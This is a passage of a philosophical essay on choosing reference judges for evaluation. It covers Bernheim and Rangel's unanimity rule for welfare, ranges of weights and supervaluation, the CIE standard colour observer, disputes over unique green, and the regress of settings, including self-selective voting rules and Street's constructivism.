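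A relation that uses only pairs can go in a circle, as the choices between a, b and c showed. Salant and Rubinstein rule this out by adding the condition that if a person picks x from each of two menus, possibly in different frames, there must be a frame in which they would pick x from the two menus combined. Someone who takes the best option in a good mood and the worst in a bad mood doesn't meet this condition. They take the middle option over the best one in a bad mood and over the worst one in a good mood, but they never take it from all three. Neither relation ranks any of the three options above another, so the middle one is still unbeaten.

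In another of their examples, a buyer has a score in mind for each product, multiplies it by the number of advertisements for that product, and picks the product with the highest total. A product with a score of 10 and one advertisement totals 10, so it loses to a product with a score of 2 and six advertisements, which totals 12. Any product can win with enough advertising, so the unanimity rule ranks nothing, even though a simple formula predicts everything the buyer does.

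The settings can also agree and all be wrong. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who ranks four options c, b, a, d on one occasion and d, b, a, c on another. Both rankings put b above a. But suppose that whenever this person mistakenly reverses two options, they also reverse everything between them in their real ranking. Then the real ranking behind both reports must be either c, a, b, d or d, a, b, c, and both of these put a above b. This pattern of mistakes is only an assumption, but it shows that unanimity doesn't rule out an error that affects every admissible setting.

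### A range of weights

The group can treat weights in the same way. Amartya Sen developed this idea in 1970, called it partial comparability, and illustrated it with Nero playing his fiddle while Rome burned. Most people would say that the other Romans lost more than Nero gained. They can say this without an exact rate for converting his pleasure into other people's suffering, as long as every rate they find believable gives the same answer.

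Sen therefore kept a set of admissible weightings and ranked one option at least as high as another only if its total was at least as high under all of them. If the set contains every positive weighting, the group can rank two options only if its members already agree on their order. If it contains just one weighting, the ranking is complete.

Suppose Ana and Ben use the range scale, and the group thinks Ana's weight should be between 0.4 and 0.6, with Ben getting the rest. The table gives the scores of their four recordings and of E, the compromise worth 0.4 to each.

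| Ana's weight | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

D always comes last, and B always beats C. But A overtakes C when Ana's weight passes 0.5, and overtakes B at about 0.53, so the rule does not rank A against B or C.

The rankings so far hold with any positive weights, so the group did not need to limit the weights to reach them. Limiting the weights does let the group rank recordings B and E, which its members disagree about. Ana prefers E, by 0.4 to 0.1, and Ben prefers B, but B ranks above E at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6.

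### True on every admissible setting

Philosophers use a similar idea, called supervaluation, to explain vague words. Bas van Fraassen introduced the technique in 1966, and Kit Fine applied it to vagueness in 1975. We can reasonably draw the line between thin and not thin in many places. On this account, "Bert is thin" is true if it is true on every reasonable way of drawing the line, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise indeterminate.

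With Ana's weight between 0.4 and 0.6, "B is better than C" is therefore true, "D is better than A" is false, and "A is better than B" is indeterminate. On the supervaluation account, this means there is no correct answer about A and B, whereas on Williamson's view of vagueness there would be one that nobody could discover.

On this account, an "either-or" statement can be true when neither half is. At every admissible weight, either A or B scores at least as high as everything else, so it is true that one of them is at least as good as all the rest. But this is true of neither A nor B individually. Some philosophers find that hard to accept, though it is enough to let the group ignore the other recordings. The account also avoids the contradiction that Hájek found with cut-offs below 100%, because if ten claims are each true on every admissible setting, all ten are true together on every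 admissible setting.

A range of weights still has sharp endpoints, and where they fall can affect the result. A scores at least as much as E for every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. If the range started at 0.39, E would score higher at that weight, 0.40 to 0.39, and "A is at least as good as E" would go from true to indeterminate. It is hard to imagine a good reason for choosing 0.4 over 0.39. A supporter of the account can reply that "admissible" is vague too, but then somebody has to say which ranges are admissible.

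### Deciding which settings to leave out

The main objection is that choosing the admissible settings brings back the choice that the rule was meant to avoid. In the party example, leaving out Ana's state after the concert puts jazz above folk, and leaving out her tired state puts cello above jazz. Leaving out both gives a complete ranking, but only because just one state remains. Someone who wants a particular record to win can argue about which states to admit instead of about the records.

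The rule does make this choice less important. Admitting another state can remove a ranking but can't reverse it. So two people whose lists share even one state can't reach opposite conclusions, although one may have a ranking where the other has none. People who each pick a single state can easily reach opposite conclusions.

Bernheim and Rangel point out that if Ana decided which of her choices to trust, that decision would be one more choice, which she would have to make in some state. If the group treats it like her other choices, it can only remove rankings. If the group lets it overrule them, somebody has to justify that, and asking Ana whether to trust that decision repeats the problem.

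Bernheim and Rangel instead propose leaving out choices in which the person misunderstood the options. Suppose someone picks x when they hear both options described aloud, but picks y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the choice of x is the better guide to what they prefer. American visitors to Britain sometimes look left and step in front of traffic coming from the right, but this doesn't show that they wanted to be hit.

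Bernheim later defined mistakes without mentioning true preferences, since it would be circular to define mistakes as choices that go against true preferences and then infer true preferences from the choices that aren't mistakes. In his example, Norma has seen apples in a red box and pears in a yellow one, but she misremembers the pears as bananas and picks the yellow box. This is a mistake if she would have picked the red box after looking inside again. So a mistake requires a false belief about the options that conflicts with information the person has, and a different choice once the belief is corrected. Regret is not enough, because Norma may wish she had picked the red box simply because she feels differently now. She identifies the error if she says "I forgot there were pears in this box".

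Economists can test for some errors of this kind. An investment of $10 that grows by 6% a day is worth about $24 after 15 days. Suppose Norman would pay less for this investment than for a plain promise of $24 in 15 days, and he fails a test on compound interest. Bernheim would then leave out Norman's offer for the investment and keep the one for the promise.

Inattention is harder to deal with. Someone who overlooks an option is wrong about what is available, but people can also know all the facts and think harder about some than others. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that shoppers bought less when price tags included sales tax, and treated purchases made without the tax on the tag as mistakes. Bernheim objects that shoppers knew about the tax, according to the study's own survey. They might have forgotten it at the shelf, which would be a mistake. But the new tags might have made them think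 more about what else they could do with the money, which is just a different way of weighing the purchase.

### Is there a rational person inside?

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden develop Sugden's objection to the idea of a perfectly rational agent hidden inside each person. They argue that nobody has explained how such an agent would arrive at consistent preferences.

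In their example, Joe goes to a cafeteria and takes cake or fruit, depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings, but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If this knowledge still doesn't determine which is better, he will feel drawn to whichever is at the front, and he breaks no principle of reasoning by taking it. So choices could still depend on the display after every error is removed.

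Bernheim answered Sugden's later criticisms in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021). He had already dropped the idea of true preferences in 2016. Like Slovic, he thinks it more likely that people construct their preferences when they have to choose, and may do so differently each time. His method excludes choices based on misunderstandings but doesn't require the remaining choices to be consistent. If SuperReasoner understands the food equally well wherever it is, both of his choices count, and the rule doesn't rank cake and fruit. This is a good answer to the charge of assuming an inner rational agent. Infante and colleagues' argument is a stronger objection to Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who want to steer people towards what they would choose without errors and so need those choices to be consistent.

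*The econ within or the econ above* defends removing errors by appealing to structural rationality, which is about whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than by assuming an inner agent who reasons flawlessly.

The group also has to decide what counts as the same option. Infante and colleagues borrow an argument from Michael Bacharach that Joe may see "the cake at the front" and "the cake at the back" as different things, which would make his choices consistent from his point of view. Bernheim and Rangel accept that almost any feature of a situation could be part of the option. But if every feature were, each option would appear in only one situation, and Ana's choice on Monday would be no guide to her choice on Tuesday. They therefore leave out features of the choosing itself, for practical reasons. Dalton and Ghosal, in *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* (2010), argue instead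 that frames do matter for welfare. The group can't settle this from Joe's choices, because it has to decide what he was choosing between before it can interpret them.

### When the rule gives no answer

Often the group can report a range, as with the prices of the music dictionaries. In Bernheim's example, someone would sell two football tickets for as little as $50 in some conditions but would want $60 in others. If somebody offers $55, Bernheim would admit that the answer is unclear, or look for evidence that some of the person's valuations rest on a misunderstanding. But there may be no misunderstanding. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, the students all knew what a coffee mug was, but they typically valued one at $7.12 if they already owned it and at $3.12 if they were choosing between the mug and money.

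The group shouldn't treat a missing ranking as a tie. Suppose Ana has the cello suite and somebody offers to swap it for the jazz record. The rule doesn't rank these two, so if she treats them as tied, she may as well accept. She can then swap jazz for folk for the same reason, and she ends up with an album she likes less than the cello suite in every state. She can prevent this by remembering what she has given up and refusing any swap that would leave her with something worse.

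When someone still has to choose, Ana can pick any of the unbeaten options, and a friend choosing for her can pick the cheaper one or toss a coin. Chambers and Hayashi (2008), in *Choice and individual welfare*, propose building a complete ranking from how often a person chooses each option. If we go by how often Ana prefers one to the other, cello ranks above jazz when her three states are equally common, but jazz ranks higher if she is tired more than half the time.

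A cautious group could instead choose the recording that would fall behind the other by less in the worst case, if the group had the weights wrong. With Ana's weight between 0.4 and 0.6, B is never more than 0.14 behind A, while A can be 0.24 behind B, so the group would choose B. But if the group also admitted weights up to 0.7, B could be 0.33 behind, and the group would choose A.

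## A reference person in practice: the standard observer of colour

Two paints can look identical even though they reflect different mixtures of wavelengths. A manufacturer could ask someone whether two such paints match, but people with normal colour vision sometimes disagree. Since 1931, manufacturers have been able to check instead whether the paints match for a "standard observer", an imaginary person whose responses the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) published as a table of numbers. The CIE had to choose whose vision to measure, in what conditions, and how much weight to give each person, much as a group does when it chooses a setting for judging melodies.

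### The matching experiment

The table comes from experiments that W. D. Wright and John Guild carried out separately in London in the 1920s. Broadbent, in *Calculation from the original experimental data of the CIE 1931 RGB standard*, reconstructs what they did. Each of Wright's observers looked at a small square with two halves. One half showed light of a single wavelength, and the other showed a mixture of red, green and blue light. The observer adjusted the mixture until the halves looked the same, and Wright recorded the amounts:

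test light = r × red + g × green + b × blue

The three shares r, g and b add up to 1. Some single-wavelength lights are too vivid for any mixture to match. For these, the observer added a little red, green or blue to the test light, and that amount counted as negative. The square was about 2 degrees across, the apparent size of a 1.7 cm patch seen from 50 cm away, so its light fell on the centre of the retina.

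Wright's ten observers gave similar matches for single wavelengths but differed widely when they matched white. The share of red ranged from 0.15 to 0.35, and the share of green from 0.32 to 0.54. Broadbent attributes these differences to a yellow pigment in front of the centre of the retina, which some people have more of than others.

The pigment affected the other matches much less because Wright set each observer's units of red, green and blue by that person's own matches to a particular yellow and a particular blue-green. The pigment dims a single-wavelength light without changing its make-up, and these personal units cancel the dimming. White light contains many wavelengths, and the pigment removes more of the blue than of the red, so the units can't cancel its effect. This is part of why Wright's observers agreed closely: he had given each of them a separate scale.

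### Averaging seventeen people

Guild had tested seven observers more than a year before Wright began. He made his red, green and blue with coloured filters instead of single-wavelength lights. He published nothing until 1931. By then Wright had converted his own results to the standard red, green and blue lights of Guild's laboratory and published them. Guild noticed that they were almost identical to his own for the same lights, so he averaged the two sets.

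Guild's and Wright's groups seem to have counted equally, which would give each of Guild's observers a weight of 1/14 and each of Wright's 1/20. Broadbent finds that a plain average of the two groups' tables comes close to the figures Guild published. The figures alone can't prove equal weighting, because the two tables are so alike that any reasonable weights would give nearly the same result, but a 1932 paper by Guild and a colleague also refers to the "mean of Guild's and Wright's results". The later standard, ISO/CIE's *CIE Standard colorimetric observers* (1991), instead describes an average of the results for 17 observers, which suggests a weight of 1/17 each.

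The choice of weights could have mattered if the groups had disagreed. Weighting individuals equally, instead of groups, moves the average by 3/34, or about 9%, of the gap between the two groups' averages. Where that gap is 0.01, the average moves by less than 0.001.

The rest of the procedure was poorly documented. Guild smoothed the curves by hand and never fully explained how. He also corrected an error in one of Wright's figures without identifying it. Nobody published the smoothed averages used in the final calculation, so Broadbent had to work backwards from the standard to recover them.

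*The Construction of Colorimetry by Committee* (Johnston, 1996) describes how this became an international standard. The American delegate, Irwin Priest, received Guild's report only a couple of months before the CIE met in 1931, and he and Guild settled on a system in the week before the meeting. Priest preferred the British data to American measurements because two laboratories with different equipment had got the same answer. The delegates accepted the proposal unanimously. The French and German committees later reversed their votes, but enough countries remained in favour.

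For all the haste, the result was exact. The current table lists three numbers for every wavelength from 360 to 830 nanometres. To find how a light looks to the standard observer, multiply its power P at each wavelength λ by the first of these numbers, x̄, and add up the results:

X = Σ P(λ) x̄(λ)

Doing the same with the other two columns gives Y and Z. Two lights match for the standard observer if and only if they have the same X, Y and Z. The table's values below 400 and above 700 nanometres are extrapolations, because Wright and Guild didn't test those wavelengths.

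ISO/CIE call the standard observer "an ideal observer", but unlike Firth's, it doesn't know more or see better than other people. It is closer to the written-out version of Fred's ranking, because the table would have stayed the same even if the seventeen people had later lost their sight.

### A match is not a preference

The standard observer specifies nearly everything that a setting requires. The people are Wright's and Guild's observers, and their state includes normal colour vision, enough light for the eye's colour receptors to work properly, and a 2-degree field. The question format is to adjust a mixture until the two halves of the field look the same. Wright and Guild also had to choose units and weights before they could average the results.

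Even the format of the question can affect the results of colour matching. Ragoo, Farup and Wold (2024), in *Apparatus and method for measuring individual color-matching functions*, compare the format described above with one in which the observer always matches the same white, using a test light and two of the three coloured lights. If colour matches added up, both formats would give the same table. In one researcher's experiments, matches to white differed more than matches in the other format from the predictions of a later standard observer, which the CIE adopted in 1964.

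But an observer who says that two halves look the same is reporting a perception, and needn't like either of them. Since a match doesn't express a preference, nobody has to decide whose preference is stronger. The units let us compare different people's measurements, but not how much each person gains.

Books on colour in the mid-nineteenth century often combined the measurement of colours with rules about which ones look good together. Johnston quotes an 1846 book by the artist David Ramsay Hay, who called blue the most "cool and pleasing to the eye" of the primary colours. Researchers later narrowed the subject to what they could express mathematically, and dropped questions about which colours are pleasing. Ana can therefore use the standard observer to check whether a second tin of paint will match the first, but not to decide whether to paint her kitchen blue.

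### Why one observer was not enough

In 1964 the CIE added another standard observer, based on 67 people who matched colours in a 10-degree field (about 9 cm across at a distance of 50 cm) while ignoring roughly the central 4 degrees. The yellow pigment is thinner away from the centre of the retina, so two colours that match in a small patch may not match in a large one. The CIE recommends the 1931 observer for fields between about 1 and 4 degrees across and the 1964 observer for larger ones. The official answer to whether two paints match can therefore depend on how large an area of paint someone is looking at.

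The 1931 observer also has a known fault. The CIE built into it an earlier table of how bright each wavelength looks. As Ragoo and colleagues explain, this table understates the eye's sensitivity to short wavelengths, which causes errors at the blue and violet end of the spectrum. Judd and Vos worked out a correction, but the CIE never adopted it as a standard. Standards are hard to change once people use them. In 1939 Britain and America rejected a German proposal for an additional standard light source because, according to Johnston, it would have disrupted established practice.

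Age matters too, because the lens of the eye absorbs more light as people get older. Ragoo and colleagues cite an estimate that its density rises by 38% between the ages of 20 and 60. In 2006 the CIE published a model that calculates an average observer for a given age and field size.

Two people of the same age can still see different matches. Asano, Fairchild and Blondé (2016), in *Individual Colorimetric Observer Model*, extended the 2006 model with eight numbers for each person. These give the person's differences from the average in the density of the lens, the density of the yellow pigment, and the density and peak sensitivity of the pigment in each of the three kinds of colour receptor. Setting all eight to zero gives the CIE's average observer.

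To find out how much each number varies, Asano and colleagues collected earlier studies of the eye. They gave every study the same weight, because the methods were so different that any other weights would have been "arbitrary". The density of the yellow pigment varied most, with a standard deviation of about 37% of the average. Combining the studies made people seem to differ more than they do, probably because measurement errors added to the real differences. The team therefore adjusted the figures to fit colour matches made by 75 people, which roughly halved the estimated variation in the receptors, and tested the result on another 76 people.

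The model can simulate thousands of different observers and show how many would see two colours as a match. A film studio could use it to check whether a colour adjustment will look right to most of the audience. Like the unanimity rule, this method keeps many admissible judges instead of one, but the studio can accept a colour that looks wrong to a few of them.

It is less clear that the CIE draws the line between its two older observers in the right place. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Effect of observer age and stimulus size on the performance of CIE* with 30 people in their early twenties and 30 aged 60 to 86. Participants saw a coloured panel between two others and said which of the two differed more from it. Each person made 900 judgements. The panels were 8.6 degrees across, and seven people from each age group later repeated the task at 2.9 degrees. The table shows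 how badly each standard observer predicted their judgements, with lower numbers meaning smaller errors.

| Who judged, and field size | Error of the 1931 observer | Error of the 1964 observer |
|---|---|---|
| Younger people, 8.6 degrees | 81.3 | 35.5 |
| Older people, 8.6 degrees | 39.4 | 56.0 |
| Younger people, 2.9 degrees | 78.3 | 37.0 |
| Older people, 2.9 degrees | 43.4 | 71.8 |

The CIE recommends the 1964 observer for the larger panels and the 1931 observer for the smaller ones, but the 1964 observer did better for younger people and the 1931 observer for older people, whatever the panel size. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because the 1931 observer's insensitivity to blue happens to resemble the effect of an ageing lens.

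They had chosen colours that the 2006 model predicted would look different to young and old people, so the experiment probably exaggerates the importance of age in everyday life. The follow-up was also small. The 2006 model generally predicted judgements better than the earlier standard observers did, but entering the participants' age and field size didn't always give the best predictions. Ragoo and colleagues describe another study, by Li and colleagues, in which the 2-degree version of the 2006 model did best at predicting matches in a 2-degree field. The CIE was right that one observer can't represent everyone in every condition, but it hasn't yet found which conditions to specify.

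### Unique green

Whether two colours match is one of the easier questions about colour. It is harder to say which green is "unique green", a green with no trace of blue or yellow. People with normal colour vision pick different samples, even in the same light and against the same background.

In *Perceptual Variation, Realism, and Relativization*, Jonathan Cohen takes up an example from C. L. Hardin in which you and a colleague look at the same coloured chip, and it looks unique green to you and slightly bluish to her. Asking more people won't help, because they will disagree too. There is also no independent test of the chip's colour, since measuring the light it reflects doesn't settle whether that light is bluish. Hardin and Cohen think any choice of a "normal" observer would be arbitrary. Hardin concludes that nothing is really coloured. Cohen prefers to say that the chip is unique green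 for you and bluish green for your colleague, and that neither of you is wrong.

Alex Byrne and David Hilbert, who think colours are physical properties of surfaces, reply that one of you may be right even if nobody can find out which. If detectives can't work out who killed Professor Plum, it doesn't follow that nobody did. If Byrne and Hilbert are right, the question about the chip was already well-defined without naming an observer.

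Cohen answers that we have good reason to believe somebody killed Plum, who is lying in the ballroom with a knife in his back, and we understand how a murderer could escape detection. We have no similar reason to believe that one viewer's green is the correct one, and researchers have looked for a standard for centuries without success.

The long search is only moderate evidence, since people sometimes solve very old problems. Cohen has a better argument in *Color and Perceptual Variation Revisited*. Byrne and Michael Tye had pointed out that scientists still know little about how the brain represents colour or why colour vision evolved. Cohen replies that more knowledge would explain why the chip looks bluish to your colleague but not to you, but we would still have to decide which of you sees it correctly. Evolution is unlikely to settle this, because human eyes evolved in many kinds of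 light and against many backgrounds. Even for one person, a chip can look unique green against one background and not against another. Byrne and Hilbert could still be right, but they would need a theory of accurate perception that favours one viewer, and they can't yet say what it would be.

Mario Gómez-Torrente defends objective colours differently, by comparing "green" with "hot". He suggests that people just draw the line in different places. If Zed calls water hot from 35°C and Wy only from 40°C, they can both be right about water at 35°C, although its temperature doesn't depend on either of them. Hansen (2017), in *A New Argument from Interpersonal Variation to Subjectivism about Color*, replies that they would still have to agree about which of two baths is hotter, whereas people can disagree about which of two colours is greener. Wy and Zed might both see light at 516 nanometres as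 unique green, yet disagree about whether light at 510 or at 522 is greener, so "greener" depends on the viewer, as "tastier" does.

Gómez-Torrente could say that either Wy or Zed is mistaken, but that would overrule a normal observer, which his account was meant to avoid. Someone could instead doubt the evidence. Hansen notes that Keith Allen has questioned whether experiments show such wide differences over unique green.

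The CIE didn't need to settle any of this, because its table is used to determine whether two chips match, not whether either looks bluish. A committee could extend the standard by declaring that light at 516 nanometres is unique green. The question would then have exactly one answer, but choosing 510 instead would make little practical difference. Choosing the wrong table for matching paints would matter more, because paints that were supposed to match would look different on people's walls.

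### What beauty and good lives lack

The 1931 standard worked despite its hand-drawn curves and uncertain weights, partly because its purpose was narrow. When the CIE discussed colour in 1924, its committee chairman, Charles Fabry, proposed dealing with the physical side and leaving out the psychology. As CIE's *Colorimetric Observers* explains, the standard predicts whether two colours will look alike to people it fits, in the same viewing conditions, and lets laboratories compare measurements made at different times and places. A dye works and a clothing factory benefit from using the same table even if a slightly different one would have been better. Ana and Ben need a shared table of beautiful melodies much less, because they can listen to different melodies.

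A standard might still work for a narrow question about beauty. A café owner could build a "standard listener" from a survey and use it to predict which recordings customers will enjoy. Jurjako's comparison between colours and reasons for action is more ambitious, because people expect much more from reasons than predictions of responses.

The standard also works because most people with normal colour vision see nearly the same matches. Priest trusted the data because the averages of two groups agreed, but this doesn't show that the individuals in each group agree. In the singing study by Bruder and colleagues, the German and American averages also agreed closely, although individual listeners did not. By Priest's test, those averages would have been a good basis for a standard listener, but that standard would have predicted individual tastes badly, even though it would have predicted a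 new group's average well.

Colour has a milder version of this problem. Ragoo and colleagues say that standard observers predict individual people's matches poorly, and newer screens make the differences easier to see because their red, green and blue each cover a narrow band of wavelengths. *Redefinition of current display colour spaces based on CIE 2015 colour-matching functions* (Grieb, 2026) reports that the 1931 table doesn't always give acceptable matches between modern types of display.

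These failures are at least easy to notice. If the table predicts that two screens will match and an editor sees one as pinker, the table is wrong about that editor, whatever the editor's taste. Researchers have tried to correct the errors behind such complaints by defining the later observers.

Suppose instead that the standard listener gives a recording 9 out of 10 and Ana finds it dull. If the standard is only supposed to predict what she enjoys, it is wrong, and the café owner can find that out by asking her. If it is supposed to measure beauty, its supporters can reply that Ana is a poor judge, as Hume might have said of someone with little practice. Her reaction can then show that the standard is wrong only if people have already agreed on whose reactions count.

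Mistakes about a good life are even harder to detect. An editor can compare two screens side by side, but Ana can't live both forty years as a cellist in Lisbon and forty years as a village doctor to compare them. If a standard judge recommends the village and she is unhappy there, the advice may have been bad, or she might have been even unhappier in Lisbon. If she is happy, the village may have suited her from the start, or it may have changed what she wants.

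## Whether a definite answer gives anyone a reason

Suppose Ana must choose between the cellist's life and the doctor's. Her friends ask her the same question, in the same words, in two settings that each give exactly one answer. She is rested both times, but she prefers the doctor's life after reading about the village and the cellist's after a wet February there. Ana now knows two definite facts about her preferences, but she still doesn't know which life to choose.

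Neither setting rests on false information, so her friends can't reject either on that ground. One friend favours the visit because nobody can learn from books what it is like to live somewhere. Another favours the books because visiting in a wet month can make anyone forget the other eleven. Each friend is judging one setting better than the other, which is itself an evaluation.

### The regress of settings

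The friends' difficulty can be written as an argument:

1. An evaluation has a definite answer only when somebody has supplied a setting.
2. Two settings can be equally definite and give opposite answers.
3. To have a reason to follow one answer instead of the other, people need a reason to favour one setting.
4. "This setting is better than that one" is an evaluation, so it has a definite answer only when somebody has supplied a further setting for judging settings.
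5. The further setting has rivals too, so people need a reason to favour it, and so on without end.
6. Therefore, supplying settings is never enough to give anyone a reason to follow an answer.

This argument is about authority and doesn't make any answer less definite. It remains true that Ana prefers the doctor's life after reading and the cellist's life after visiting. An endless series is often harmless, as with the whole numbers. This one is a problem because each setting was supposed to get its authority from the next, and there is no last setting to supply it.

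Improving the judge doesn't end the regress, because someone can always propose a further change. If the judge is ten copies of Ana thinking about the two lives for a thousand years, someone could ask for a hundred copies, or for a second team to check the first team's reasoning. People would then need a standard for deciding which of these changes were improvements. Enoch asked why anyone should correct a person's wants if wanting is what makes things good. Uncorrected wants raise a similar problem, because a group that uses Ana's ordinary state has also picked one state out of many.

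### Stopping by stipulation

The group can simply announce that "best recording" will mean the one Ana prefers on Monday evening, without claiming that this is the right way to judge recordings. Such a stipulation avoids the regress because nobody has said that one setting is better than another.

Stipulation works well when people need the same answer and hardly care which one it is, as with the side of the road to drive on. When they do care, it works badly, because Ben's friends can just as easily stipulate that "better" means better by Ben's preferences. Stipulation doesn't help Ana either. She could stipulate that "better" means better by her preferences after reading, and it would follow that the doctor's life is better, but she would still have to decide whether to live it.

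### Settings that endorse themselves

A setting might seem more trustworthy if someone judging from it would choose it over the alternatives. Economists have studied this test for voting rules. *Self-selective social choice functions* calls a rule that fails the test inconsistent, because the rule "rejects itself according to its own rationale".

The test is too easy to pass when it is applied to one person's states of mind. Suppose a novel contains no false statements or bad logic but turns most of its readers into egoists. Ana, who is generous, learns that it would convert her too. Before reading it, she wants people to go by her present values, because she thinks the novel would corrupt her. After reading it, she would want them to go by her new values, because she would think she had finally seen the truth. Her states of mind before and after reading therefore both pass the test. A skilled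 brainwasher could also make Ana grateful for the brainwashing, so her new state would pass too.

Some voting rules do fail. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) gives two examples with five voters and four options. In the first, three voters rank the options P, Q, R, S from best to worst, and two rank them Q, R, S, P. Under the plurality rule, the option with the most first places wins, so P beats Q by 3 to 2. The Borda count here gives four points for a first place, three for a second, and so on, so Q beats P by 17 to 14.

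Suppose the same five people vote on which rule to use, and each wants the rule that picks the song they like more. Three want plurality and two want the Borda count. With only two options, both rules pick the option the majority prefers, so people using the Borda count would vote to replace it with plurality.

In the second example, two of the five people put P first, and the other three put Q, R and S first, one each. P wins under plurality with two first places. But Q is first or second on everybody's list and wins the Borda count by 16 to 11. Three of the five prefer Q to P, so if the group used plurality to choose between the two rules, it would replace plurality with the Borda count.

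Koray (2000), in *Self-selective social choice functions verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorems*, studied rules that treat all options alike and pick any option that everyone ranks first. If people can have any rankings, the only such rules that always choose themselves over rival rules are dictatorships, which pick one particular person's favourite. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* extends this result to votes in which the current rule faces one rival at a time.

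A dictatorship passes the test because no other rule could give the dictator a better result. If Ana is the dictator, for example, her favourite song wins. But in a group of five people, each person could be the dictator, and each would choose their own dictatorship. The test therefore supports naming a single reference person, but it can't determine which person to name.

The exception is a rule that picks the option that would beat every other in two-way majority votes. When such an option exists, this rule always passes, and it is the only rule that does so while treating all voters alike. But there may be no such option. If three people have the rankings from Ana's three moods, for example, the majority preferences form a cycle. Other rules can pass if a constitution bans some of their rivals in advance, but then somebody has to choose the constitution.

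In a more gradual version of the test, Ana's present self approves a slight improvement, such as a good night's sleep, then the rested Ana approves the next one, and so on. Hardly anyone would dispute that the first few steps are sensible. Later she has to choose between becoming more sympathetic and becoming more detached, and whichever she chooses, she might afterwards approve of her choice.

### Stopping at a purpose

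A purpose can favour one setting without anyone claiming that it is better in general, as matching paints favoured the standard observer of colour. If Ana wants to know which life she is less likely to abandon within two years, the February visit is probably the better guide, and her friends could check by asking people who moved to similar villages. If she wants a life she will be proud of at eighty, her feelings during one wet month may be less useful.

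A definite answer gives a reason only to someone who has the purpose behind it. Whether it matters more to stay in a job for two years or to be proud of it at eighty is another evaluation, so the regress can start again. In practice it often doesn't, because people already share a purpose and nobody asks them to defend it.

Ana's friends could compare the two lives using the state of mind in which she is most accurate about things they can check, such as rents and train times. As with Enoch's watch, this makes sense only if one life is better whatever Ana wants. Similarly, physicists prefer simple theories partly because simple theories have often turned out to be true, but this doesn't show that a simple set of values is better than a complicated one.

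### Knowing the answer and still asking what to do

Suppose a magazine's editors have agreed to judge attractiveness by Fred's preferences, and they know that he ranks the woman above the slime mould. They can still wonder which to put on the cover. They are asking what to do, whereas Moore's open question was whether something with a given natural property is good. Some philosophers think the question of what to do would remain open even if the editors knew what was good.

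In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) presses this challenge against realists, who think that some things are good or right regardless of anyone's attitudes. He directs it at Timothy Williamson, the philosopher who holds that "thin" has an exact boundary. Williamson argues that people often state truths about value that don't depend on anyone's mind, and that they know many of these truths. Clarke-Doane grants both claims but argues that they don't settle what to do.

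Suppose we ought to kill one person to save five. Suppose also that another community has a word, "ought-twin", for a different property, and that we ought-twin not to kill the one. Both communities could know every fact about both properties, but one would kill and the other wouldn't. Anyone who knows about both properties has to decide whether to do what they ought to do or what they ought-twin to do. It doesn't help that we ought to follow "ought", because we also ought-twin to follow "ought-twin".

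A realist might answer that people can know what they ought to do without being moved to do it. Clarke-Doane replies that he is talking about deciding, which is different from being motivated. A realist might also say that "ought" refers to a more natural property than ought-twin, one that marks a real division in the world. Clarke-Doane responds with an example from Matti Eklund, in which two communities apply "tasty" to different foods and one happens to like whatever contains a certain chemical element. That community's word marks a more natural division, but nobody would conclude that its members have better taste. A realist could also deny that the property ought-twin exists, but people could still ask whether to be guided by "ought" at all.

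The best reply is that concluding "I ought to do this" is the same as settling on doing it. Clarke-Doane asks what "settling" means. If it is a factual relation between knowledge and action, there is also a "settling-twin" relation, and the problem returns. If it means committing oneself, the commitment ends the problem, but a commitment isn't a piece of knowledge.

Many people will still find it easy to know what Fred prefers and wonder what to do, but odd to conclude sincerely that they ought, all things considered, to save the five and then wonder whether to save them. But the second may seem odd because people who say "I ought to" have usually made up their minds already. If realists object to using a reference person because the editors can know Fred's preferences and still not know what to do, Clarke-Doane's argument means they have to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to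 values that are independent of everyone. The argument doesn't show that realism is false, and Clarke-Doane thinks that realism is true in Williamson's sense.

Clarke-Doane also suspects that people may not need facts about value to decide what to do. Someone who sees a child drowning needs to know that the child will die without help and that they can help, but they don't also need to check that helping would be good.

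### Starting from your own values

Sharon Street, a philosopher who thinks that all reasons depend on what people value, would say that the regress requires Ana to choose a setting before she values anything, which is impossible because she already values many things. On Street's view, known as constructivism, something is a reason for Ana if the judgement that it is a reason survives scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements about reasons. She can question any of her values, but she has to rely on her other values to do so.

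This gives Ana a way to choose between the two settings. If she admires people who persist, and knows that bad weather has often made her give up things she later missed, she has a reason to discount her feelings in February. Someone with a different character might have no such reason. Ana's values depend on her upbringing and could have been different, but her choice isn't arbitrary from her own point of view.

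Ana's values may also fail to favour either setting. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, argues that theories like this one produce too many ideal selves to settle what the actual person ought to do. Tossing a coin to choose between two careers seems careless, even though people sometimes choose a breakfast cereal that way. Horne proposes assessing the ideal selves' options from a single perspective, without appealing to objective values. Preferring Ana's wishes about her own desires wouldn't be neutral either. If she wants a rival cellist to fail and also wishes she didn't want this, both are desires, and it takes a further judgement to give the second priority.

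A person's values can also conflict over time. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses two interpretations of the case that Street distinguished. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight, and on Tuesday he regrets having scheduled an agonising operation for that day. Street points out that his earlier and later stages are in effect at war. If he starts from his own values, he will reach one conclusion about the operation on Monday and the opposite one on Tuesday.

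Street also accepts an unwelcome consequence of the view. If Caligula's values were perfectly coherent and favoured torturing people for fun, he would have conclusive reason to torture them. Katzke reports that Parfit thought constructivism led to nihilism, the view that nothing really matters. Street can answer that things matter to people, and that this is the only way anything could matter. But Parfit thought that everyone has a reason to avoid agony, whatever they care about.

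### Values that need no setting

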